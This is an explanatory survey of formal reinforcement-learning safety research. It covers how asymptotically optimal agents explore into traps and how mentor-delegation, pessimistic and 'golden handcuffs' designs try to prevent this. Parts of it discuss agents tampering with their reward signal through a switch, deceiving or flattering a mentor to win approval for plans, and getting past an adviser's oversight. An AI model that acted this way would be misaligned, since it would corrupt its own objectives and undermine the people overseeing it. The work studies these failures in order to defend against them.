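AIXI can explore far too little, depending on the programming language it uses to describe possible worlds. It weights each world by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length varies with the language. An agent that only makes predictions can use any language, because a different choice adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

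For any policy that a computer can carry out, however poor, there is a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights on possible worlds that makes AIXI stick to that policy. Most of the weight goes to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so nothing it observes is evidence that deviating is safe.

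To see how strong the threat has to be, take the agent behind door A, which earns 0.2 per step. It helps to rescale values so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Staying is then worth 0.2. Let w be the probability the agent gives to the theory that every other door leads to endless punishment. If the theory is false, another door is worth at most 1, so trying one is worth at most 1 − w. The agent will therefore stay if

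1 − w < 0.2,

which means that it is more than 80 per cent sure of the punishment. If it expects a harmless door to be worth 0.6, like door B, it will stay once it is more than 67 per cent sure.

Leike and Hutter's construction gives the punishing world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for the agent's ordinary beliefs, where ε can be as small as we like. The agent then expects a value of less than ε from trying something new, so it keeps to its policy as long as it expects more than ε from that policy. With ε at 0.1, the punishing world has a weight of about 91 per cent. An agent that earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones could get stuck on a policy that gets only a third of them right, although random guessing would get half.

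The threat does not work on an agent that cares only about its next reward. It also fails in an ergodic world if the agent's planning horizon keeps growing, because the agent eventually looks far enough ahead for exploring to be worthwhile. But Leike points out that with a fixed horizon, as in ordinary discounting, a dogmatic prior can trap an agent even in an ergodic world. Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind these priors as unnatural, but in 2015 they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

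### Settling for good enough

An agent with reasonable beliefs can also stop exploring too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two machines. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or switches to giving 1 forever at some unknown step. The agent begins with a 50 per cent belief that the second machine always gives 0 and a 25 per cent belief that it gives 1 from the start. It spreads the other 25 per cent over later switching times.

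With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tries the second machine once and then returns to the first gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the attempt fails. At the start, trying is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is better than the 0.5 from the first machine. Now suppose the agent tries the second machine at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is down to 1/103, so another try is worth at most

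1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45 ≈ 0.455.

The agent goes back to the first machine and never leaves it, because playing the first machine gives it no new information about the second. By the same arithmetic, the agent would not try the second machine again after any failure from step 9 onwards. If the second machine starts paying at step 1,000, from then on the agent will earn half of what it could.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has this problem in general, and called it the "good enough effect". The agent's decision not to try again is correct given what it believes, because it expects another try to be not worth the risk.

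### What it takes to be sure

Asymptotic optimality requires more than good-enough behavior in the long run. It is defined by the gap, at each step, between the value of the agent's policy and the best value attainable from its present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, also in every computable world, the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability 1.

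Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, another always pays 0, and an agent plays the second only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It does so just ten times in its first 1,000 steps, so its average gap shrinks towards zero and it meets the weak standard in this world. It fails the strong standard because, at a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 each time it plays the second machine.

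An agent must keep exploring forever to meet either standard in every computable world, because a machine that has never given a reward might start giving one tomorrow. It must also explore less and less often to meet the strong standard. An agent can do both by exploring at step t with probability 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent explores infinitely often even though the probability falls to zero.

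This works for slot machines but not in every world. Suppose a door to a much better room opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1, so it has a 29 per cent chance of never exploring while the door is open. Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem, because some other computable world has a door that opens even more rarely.

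Long routes cause a similar difficulty. Leike shows that an agent must sometimes explore for its entire effective horizon, because a reward may lie at the end of a corridor that long. At a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is about 22 steps. An agent that chooses at random between two moves has about a 1 in 4 million chance of making 22 correct moves in a row.

Random exploration is enough in a finite world with fixed rules, as long as the agent keeps returning to the same states. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, which never returns to the same point in a conversation.

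### Three thorough explorers

Three designs explore more purposefully. The first is Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 as a method for choosing between options like slot machines. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to agents that consider every computable world. The agent picks one of these worlds at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs. It acts for a full effective horizon as if that world were the real one, then picks again.

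If the chosen world predicts more reward than the real one gives, the agent finds out by acting on that prediction. The real world always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps picking it, or a world very like it, and learns how much reward the best policy gets. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best policy's shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't meet the strong standard, because it continues a bad test for the full horizon even when it would do better to stop early.

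Aslanides found that, in a small maze, Thompson sampling earned much more reward than Q-learning with random exploration. But in 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the source of reward before step 50, while an AIXI-type agent started earning reward much sooner.

The other two designs, BayesExp and Inq, plan their exploration around information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs about the world to change. Pure noise has no value to them because it doesn't change those beliefs. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, calculates how much it could learn over one effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward and checks again. The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp becomes willing to explore for smaller and smaller gains in information. It meets the weak standard as long as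 its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent in the 2019 paper. It considers "expeditions", exploratory plans of every length, and at each step it follows a given expedition of m steps with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition, so it never commits itself to a long one. It starts with only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration dies away, and by then it can predict the results of any plan. Inq was the first agent proved to meet the strong standard in every computable world, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

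That proof does not mean Inq is efficient. The formula limits the probability of a five-step expedition to 1/150 at each step. Even at that limit, the probability of choosing the same expedition five times in a row is about 1 in 76 billion.

Leike and Hutter had already objected to this kind of exploration in 2015, because BayesExp has to take actions that, according to its own model, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

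### Everything that stays possible happens

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that the danger comes from the standard itself, so a cleverer design cannot avoid it. Their theorem concerns any event an agent might cause. The event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible.

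The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption that, in the real world, the agent's value does not approach 1, the highest possible value. The agent may still get a reward of 1 infinitely often, but it cannot get that reward at nearly every step that matters to it. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

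The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to press a red button but presses it only twice. Imagine a second world that is identical except that a third press brings a reward of 1 forever. A computer could simulate this world too. The agent never presses the button a third time, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. But in the second world, each chance to press the button is worth 1, and under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below that. This gap never closes, so the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of presses and for plans that take many steps.

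The second step uses probability. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing the event, the chance that the event has not happened is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, that chance falls to zero.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, that the event happens unless the situations that lead to it take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in worlds where the No Heaven assumption fails. They class Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, although Leike and colleagues had left that question open.

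Cohen and colleagues' main example is the agent's own destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it unlikely and never tried. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

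Another experiment placed the three agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, while others were traps that held the agent forever and gave −30 at every step. The agents knew that traps existed and initially gave each square a one-in-four chance of being one, but they explored until they fell into one. Because the agents used approximate planning and looked only six steps ahead, the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it directly.

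### Applying the theorem to a tamper switch

The theorem isn't specific to destruction, so it also applies to tampering. Suppose the switch behind door C fixes the display at 0.5 instead of 1, so that pressing it gives less reward than the task, which gives 0.6. An agent that knew this would have no reason to press the switch. But if the agent can still reach the switch, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will press it anyway, in case the next press brings a reward of 1 forever. If the door then locks, the agent is stuck in a manipulation trap.

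The original switch fixes the display at 1, which breaks the No Heaven assumption, but the definition of optimality is enough to show that the agent leaves the task. While the agent stays with the task, its value is 0.6 and the best available is 1. An optimal agent has to close this gap, so it must go through door C unless it first falls into the pit behind door D.

Under the theorem, an event may instead become inaccessible, and designers can use this. If they remove the switch before the agent presses it, the theorem no longer implies that the agent will.

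### Optimal at the bottom of a pit

An agent that falls into the pit behind door D gets a reward of 0 forever, and no other policy could do better from there. The gap between the agent's policy and the best one is then zero, so the agent now counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could even meet the weak standard by walking into traps, because the best policy inside a trap can be very easy to find.

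Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with a policy that behaved well from the beginning. But no agent can guarantee low regret in every world. For example, suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever, with no clue which is which. An agent that presses the left button loses 1 per step in one of the two possible worlds, and an agent that tosses a coin loses 0.5 per step on average in both. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard that an agent can meet in every world, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that meeting even this weaker standard can doom the agent.

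Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the world is ergodic or something close to it. Leike and colleagues prove that if an agent can recover from its mistakes, closing the expected gap also drives its average regret per step to zero. Their condition is stricter than it sounds, because the value lost to past mistakes has to shrink towards zero over time. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that has to take ten steps without reward to get back to its task loses about 65 per cent of its value, no matter how long it has been running. To meet the condition there, the agent has to become more patient over time.

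Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is worse than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm that assumes bell-shaped noise usually does only slightly worse when real noise has another shape, but one that assumes there are no traps can fail completely when there are, because it doesn't account for permanent harm. A proof that an algorithm has low regret under the no-traps assumption is therefore no evidence that it can safely explore a real factory or hospital.

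Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent that updates its beliefs by probability theory learns to predict accurately even if its environment is not ergodic, as long as the real world is among those it considers. But those predictions cover only the policy it follows, and trying a new action may be a mistake it cannot undo.

The assumption is reasonable where people can make it true, as in a simulator that can restart after every crash. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a world where their children might break an arm but not their neck.

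### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires an agent that treats every computable world as possible, including one where the thousandth press of a useless button leads to paradise. Today's agents don't do this, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will destroy themselves. A language model that has read about cliffs, for example, doesn't need to drive off one to learn what happens. But the theorem does show that a designer who wants an agent to survive must let it dismiss some possibilities without testing them, and so accept that it might miss something better.

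Ruling out strange worlds doesn't make it safe to explore everything. Even if the agent in the four-door example knows that the rules never change, it will get stuck behind C or D if it tries every door. To avoid those doors, it must know something about them beforehand.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single life, without the restarts that let agents recover from mistakes in Atari games. But restarting a simulator won't undo damage to people or computers outside it, if the agent can affect them during training.

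The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent tries something with a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, but only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has tried about 20 times and has an 82 per cent chance of having survived. A designer could reasonably accept that risk for a short-lived agent. But asymptotic optimality also describes only what happens as time goes to infinity, so that agent may not live long enough to benefit from it.

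The word "incapacitated" can also mislead. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, because almost anything with broad powers can use them to destroy itself. But an agent could in principle make destruction inaccessible by becoming steadily harder to destroy, for example by making more and more backup copies, and few people would call that incapacity.

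Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and is designed to do at least as well as the mentor. Other researchers have designed agents that are pessimistic about anything unfamiliar.

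## Can asking a mentor for help keep exploration out of traps?

An agent facing four doors cannot safely learn by trial which ones lock behind it, but a mentor who already knows could show it. If the mentor chose every step, the agent would be as safe as the mentor but would never do better, and the mentor would always have to be available. Three designs try to keep most of this safety while asking for help less and less often.

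### Doing only what the adviser might do

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent the extra option of delegating to an adviser, who then chooses the action. The agent sees both the choice and the result. Kosoy has in mind jobs such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where mistakes can be fatal and no simulator captures everything that might go wrong.

The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

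- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed number ε.

The second condition is easy to meet. If ε is 1 per cent, the adviser can dither almost all the time, as long as this does no permanent harm.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it. It then repeats three steps:

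1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a small threshold.

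This is Thompson sampling with a safety check. Suppose the agent knows that door A leads to the chore, which gives a reward of 0.2 per step. One of doors B and D leads to the task, which gives 0.6 per step, and the other leads to the pit. The agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. Under both hypotheses, the adviser chooses the chore nine times in ten and the task once in ten, and never opens the door to the pit.

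The agent picks the hypothesis that the task is behind B. If the other hypothesis is true, the pit is behind B and the adviser might never open it, so the agent delegates. It learns nothing about B and D when the adviser chooses the chore. After ten delegations on average, the adviser opens the door to the task, which rules out one of the hypotheses. From then on the agent can do the task at every step and earn 0.6, while the adviser averages 0.24.

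Kosoy proves that the agent's regret is below

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The term t measures how much the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake. Regret covers the agent's whole life and ranges from 0 to 1.

The regret bound shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but slowly. With the other terms fixed, 1 − γ has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound, for example from 0.01 to about 0.0006. The same change doubles the bound on the number of delegations. Doubling the number of hypotheses almost triples the regret bound.

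The number of delegations stays limited because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about the adviser, or when there is no action it can be sure the adviser might take. The agent can therefore expect to learn something from each delegation, and a finite list of hypotheses limits how much there is to learn. Discarding unlikely hypotheses also stops the agent from delegating over every remote possibility. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, but with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the chance of that is at most 0.9 per cent.

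The theorem covers a finite number of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent can sometimes act alone in a state where it has never watched the adviser, because what it sees in one state can rule out hypotheses about another. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as more limited than this, taking an action in a given state only if it has already seen the adviser do so there.

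### Treating a corrupted state as a pit

This theorem does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the switch behind door C. The room behind that door has the highest observed reward, so an adviser who never opens it fails the second condition.

Kosoy (2017) had already addressed this problem in the essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which allows for corrupt states, where the reward signal and the adviser are no longer reliable. The adviser has to behave sensibly only in uncorrupted states, and must never move from one into a corrupt state. The agent replaces the corrupt states in each of its hypotheses with a dead end where the reward is always 0, then runs the usual algorithm.

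The switch therefore becomes another pit. Learning more about door C now makes the agent less willing to open it, because the designers have changed what the agent maximises. The agent ignores a displayed reward of 1 in a state it believes is corrupt, and the adviser's choices help it learn which states are corrupt.

MIRI points out that the protection against traps also covers harmful changes to the agent's own program, which are irreversible too.

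The weakness is the assumption about the adviser. In an essay, Kosoy calls it unrealistic for humans and notes that it makes the theory unsuitable for an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser must already be able to avoid them all. According to MIRI, a later variant lets the agent prevent some catastrophes that the adviser could not prevent alone.

An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requires even more of the adviser. Only the adviser sees the reward, so the agent has to infer it from the adviser's actions. The optimal action must then be the adviser's most likely choice, so the adviser who picks the chore nine times in ten would not qualify.

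### Are traps the right thing to worry about?

A critic told Kosoy that a capable AI system is unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and that a system that causes one on purpose is a greater worry. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also involve ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel does so deliberately, but because it is wrong about which states are corrupt.

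Kosoy's other example is a treacherous hypothesis, which predicts everything correctly for years and then, at a crucial moment, makes a false prediction that would lead the agent to do something disastrous. The agent's other hypotheses conflict with it at that moment, so the agent delegates to the adviser, whose choice counts as evidence against the treacherous hypothesis.

The reply is convincing, but it works only if the agent's list includes a hypothesis that marks the corrupt states correctly. The critic thought finding such a list was the main difficulty. Kosoy expects modelling the adviser to add little difficulty, because any highly capable system will need detailed models of the world and the people in it anyway. However, a system could model people well without being able to identify which rewards its designers would regard as corrupt.

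### Asking when there is something to learn

After proving that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. It considers every computable environment rather than a finite list of small worlds. It also considers a collection of policies that its mentor might be following. Most of the time, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. It explores only by deferring, which means letting the mentor act in its place.

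To decide whether to defer, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor if the mentor took over for the next m steps. It does this for every length m, and defers with probability

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × Vₘ,ₖ}.

Vₘ,ₖ is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring, as Mentee estimated it k steps ago, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Including the older estimates lets the mentor finish a stretch that was worth starting. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help.

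Mentee defers to the mentor with probability ηu, up to a maximum of 1, if it expects to learn u bits per step from a stretch of any length and that figure has not changed recently. With η at 0.1, Mentee always defers when it expects 10 bits per step. It defers on a tenth of steps when it expects 1 bit, and on one step in a thousand when it expects 0.01 bits.

Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. By then Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over, so it would change its behaviour if it were consistently getting less reward than the mentor would. The proof requires a bounded planning horizon and a mentor whose policy is in Mentee's collection, but it doesn't require the mentor to perform well.

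This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's in one important way. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from wherever Mentee is, so it holds even if Mentee is already in the pit. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it draws the wrong conclusions from what it has seen.

They tested Mentee on the 10 × 10 grid where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had all ended up in traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee started without this information and assigned equal probability to every policy that moves at random among a fixed set of permitted directions on each square. There are 15 possible sets for each of the 100 squares, or 15¹⁰⁰ policies in all.

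Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the other three agents and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps. Its deferral rate fell slowly, and when the mentor led it away from a source of reward, its approximate planning made it slow to return.

So a mentor who knows only what to avoid can be enough to keep an agent out of traps. But a mentor who wanders at random is easy to outperform, and the other agents had nobody to warn them about the traps, so the comparison mostly measures how much the warning helped.

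### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Outside a small grid, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore have the agent ask a mentor for help when its current state is unlike those it has already asked about. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and never observes a reward. It learns only from the mentor, who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current state before the agent acts.

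Plaut and colleagues first consider an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning a mistake that nothing later can make up for. Let μₜ be the probability that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the expected logarithm of this product for the mentor's actions minus the expected logarithm for the agent's own actions. Both products are computed in the states the agent visits.

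Learning theorists usually ask only that the average regret per step should shrink to zero. That is not enough when the chances multiply. Suppose the mentor would run no risk, while the agent runs a small risk at each step that gets smaller the longer it has to last:

| Risk at each step | Chance of surviving when T = 100 | Chance of surviving when T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | Practically zero |
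| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90% | 99% |

The average regret shrinks to zero in all three rows, but only the last agent becomes safe, because only its total regret shrinks to zero. The total over a whole lifetime falls as lifetimes get longer when the designers set the agent to be more careful the longer it has to run, although the running total cannot fall within any one lifetime.

### Applying the rule to an X-ray

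The agent has a default learner, which proposes an action based on the mentor's past answers. Among the earlier states that the agent asked about because they were unfamiliar, it finds the one nearest to its current state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the distance to that state exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows the proposal.

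Plaut and colleagues mention spots on X-rays, where a 3.1 mm spot is probably about as dangerous as a 3 mm one. Suppose a diagnostic system can order either monitoring or a biopsy, and its threshold is 0.2 mm. So far it has asked a doctor about two spots, and the doctor chose monitoring for the 3 mm spot and a biopsy for the 8 mm one.

| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest spot with the same answer | What the system does |
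|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | Monitoring | 3 mm, which is 0.1 mm away | Orders monitoring |
| 3.1 mm | Biopsy | 8 mm, which is 4.9 mm away | Asks the doctor |
| 5 mm | Monitoring | 3 mm, which is 2 mm away | Asks the doctor |

The second row shows that a familiar spot is not enough. The proposed action also has to be familiar for spots of that size.

The rule assumes local generalisation, which means that using advice from one state in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, monitoring the 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.005 to the risk, even if the doctor would have ordered a biopsy.

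### From guessing answers to earning reward

The proof turns an ordinary prediction method into a safe agent in three steps.

Plaut and colleagues first study active learning, in which a learner has to ask for the right answers. They start with a method that normally receives the correct answer after every guess, but they request answers at random on about k of the T steps and give the method only those steps. On average, this multiplies the limit on its mistakes by at most T/k. If the method would make at most 5 mistakes when given every answer, an agent that asks on about 1,000 of 10,000 steps makes at most 50 on average. This result assumes that the mentor's policy is among those the method considers.

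The second step adds the rule about unfamiliar states, so all the remaining mistakes happen in familiar states, where each adds at most L times the threshold to the regret. With L at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2 mm, 50 mistakes could add up to a regret of 0.5, which is far too much. A threshold of 0.002 mm would cut this to 0.005, but the agent might need 100 times as many questions to cover the same range of spots.

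The third step of the argument returns to rewards. At worst, one departure from what the mentor would have done reduces the reward at every later step, so Plaut and colleagues prove that the total reward lost is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret. If that regret shrinks to zero as T grows, so does the average reward lost per step. In this comparison, the mentor and the agent start from the same state but then follow their own paths, so falling into the pit counts against the agent.

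The result applies to worlds with infinitely many states and permanent traps, but it is expensive. Both the reward lost and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the share of steps on which an agent would ask for help over a lifetime of a million steps is:

| Dimensions | Share of steps |
|---|---|
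| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

So the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but in a world that takes 100 numbers to describe, it would still ask for help almost all the time after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected beforehand could make the agent ask much less often, since their agent has to learn everything by asking.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or misled

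The three designs rely on the mentor in different ways:

| | Delegative reinforcement learning | Mentee | Asking when unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | When the adviser might never take the action it has in mind | More often when it expects to learn more | When it has no similar case with the same answer |
| What the mentor must do | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Avoid traps, if exploration is to be safe | Give answers that carry over to similar states |
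| What the agent achieves | Nearly the best value possible from the start | At least the mentor's value from wherever it is | Nearly the mentor's average reward from the start |
| Where this holds | A finite list of finite decision processes | Any computable environment | Infinitely many states, with a reliable measure of distance |

A mentor's mistakes affect all three designs. Kosoy's agent checks whether the adviser might take an action, not how often. If the adviser accidentally opens the door to the pit once in 1,000 visits, the safety check allows the agent to open it too, and only the agent's own beliefs about what lies behind the door can stop it. The other two designs measure success against the mentor. If the mentor runs a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe at every step, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has zero regret, even though its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is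 37 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if they saw such a sequence. This is a reason to have the mentor act instead of approving the agent's plans. If a mentor can recognise risky actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues think it would be better to let the mentor veto them, because this interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

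All three designs also need a mentor who can respond at any moment, which is difficult if the agent acts many times a second. The adviser could instead choose a plan for a whole interval at once, but Kosoy warns that this makes the regret bound exponentially worse. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million ten-step plans. An adviser who picks the optimal action one time in ten would pick ten in a row only once in ten billion attempts.

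Even a mentor with plenty of time may be unable to take over halfway through a plan. If the agent has half built a nuclear reactor, a mentor who doesn't understand reactors may no longer be able to act safely. Kosoy suggests that the mentor keep a diary and explain the reasoning behind any complicated plan there before acting on it. Since the agent is allowed to do only what the mentor might do, it would also have to explain its plans first, in terms the mentor could have written. Kosoy concedes that this would not rule out manipulation, because the agent could write down only the arguments for a plan.

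Mentee has no defence of this kind. When it isn't deferring, it maximises observed reward, so if it works out what is behind door C, it will go in, and under the theorem this counts as outperforming the mentor. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe is safer in this respect, because it never sees a reward that it could fake and does not plan ahead to influence the mentor's answers. But their theory fixes the mentor's policy at the outset, so it doesn't cover a mentor whose judgement changes through contact with the agent, as a user's might after months of flattery. Kosoy's treatment of corruption allows for a compromised adviser, but it classes each state as either corrupt or not, while people's judgement can worsen gradually.

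Dangers that look familiar are the hardest to guard against because the agent has no reason to ask for help. Suppose the diagnostic system records only the size of each spot, and a patient with an 8 mm spot takes blood thinners that make a biopsy dangerous. The distance to the earlier 8 mm case is zero, so the system orders the biopsy without asking. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant and can measure distances perfectly. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody yet knows how to build.

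Having an adviser watch over the agent doesn't fully solve this either. Kosoy's critic imagined a paperclip-making system that builds a complicated gadget, which the adviser doesn't realise is a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that a careful adviser would never build a machine they did not understand, so the agent would not be allowed to build it either. That holds if the adviser is just as careful about each ordinary-looking step in building it. Some designs add a second safeguard by also making the agent pessimistic about whatever it has not yet ruled out.

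## Can pessimism about the unknown stop an agent from entering traps?

An optimistic learner in the four-door world opens doors until one locks behind it. A pessimistic learner assumes that anything unfamiliar may end badly, so it leaves a new door shut unless a mentor opens it first.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, like AIXI, assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds. The agent selects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across the selected worlds.

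Say the agent is doing the task behind door B, which is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that door C leads to a reward of 1 forever and a 10 per cent chance that it leads to a pit. An agent that averages over the two worlds expects 0.9 from door C and opens it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 has to keep both worlds, so it values door C at 0 and stays where it is. With β at 0.8, it would keep only the world with the reward and open the door.

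A pessimistic agent would never explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor act when its worst-case value is 0, because every option might then be disastrous.

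Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Mentee has similar guarantees, but it lacks the pessimistic agent's guarantee about events that have never happened before. For any event that a computer can recognise without too much work, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly never be the one to make it happen for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

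The proof compares the real world with a twin that is identical until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. A computer could simulate the twin too, so the agent gives it some weight at the start. Until the event happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the twin's weight relative to the real world's. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers, and causing the event is worth 0 in the worst case. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor.

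A dogmatic prior traps AIXI in the same way, except that here the threat applies only to unprecedented events, and the mentor can remove it by causing the event safely.

The chance that the protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the real world's initial weight and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. If c is 1/1,000 and a long period under the mentor has already raised w to 1/2, a failure rate below 1 per cent requires β to be above 99.9995 per cent. Without that preparation, w could be so small that β would have to be far closer to 1.

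### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. Their agent averages over possible worlds, as AIXI does. The real environment gives only rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has reason to avoid changing its behavior, because a change could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it as far as −L.

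For example, let L be 100 and the value of the agent's present policy be 0.9. A new plan will lead either to a reward of 1 forever or, with probability p, to −100 forever. The plan is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

This is more than 0.9 only if p is below 0.1/101, or about 0.001. In general, an agent whose present policy is worth v accepts the gamble only if p is below (1 − v) / (L + 1):

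| Value of present policy | Highest acceptable risk, L = 0 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

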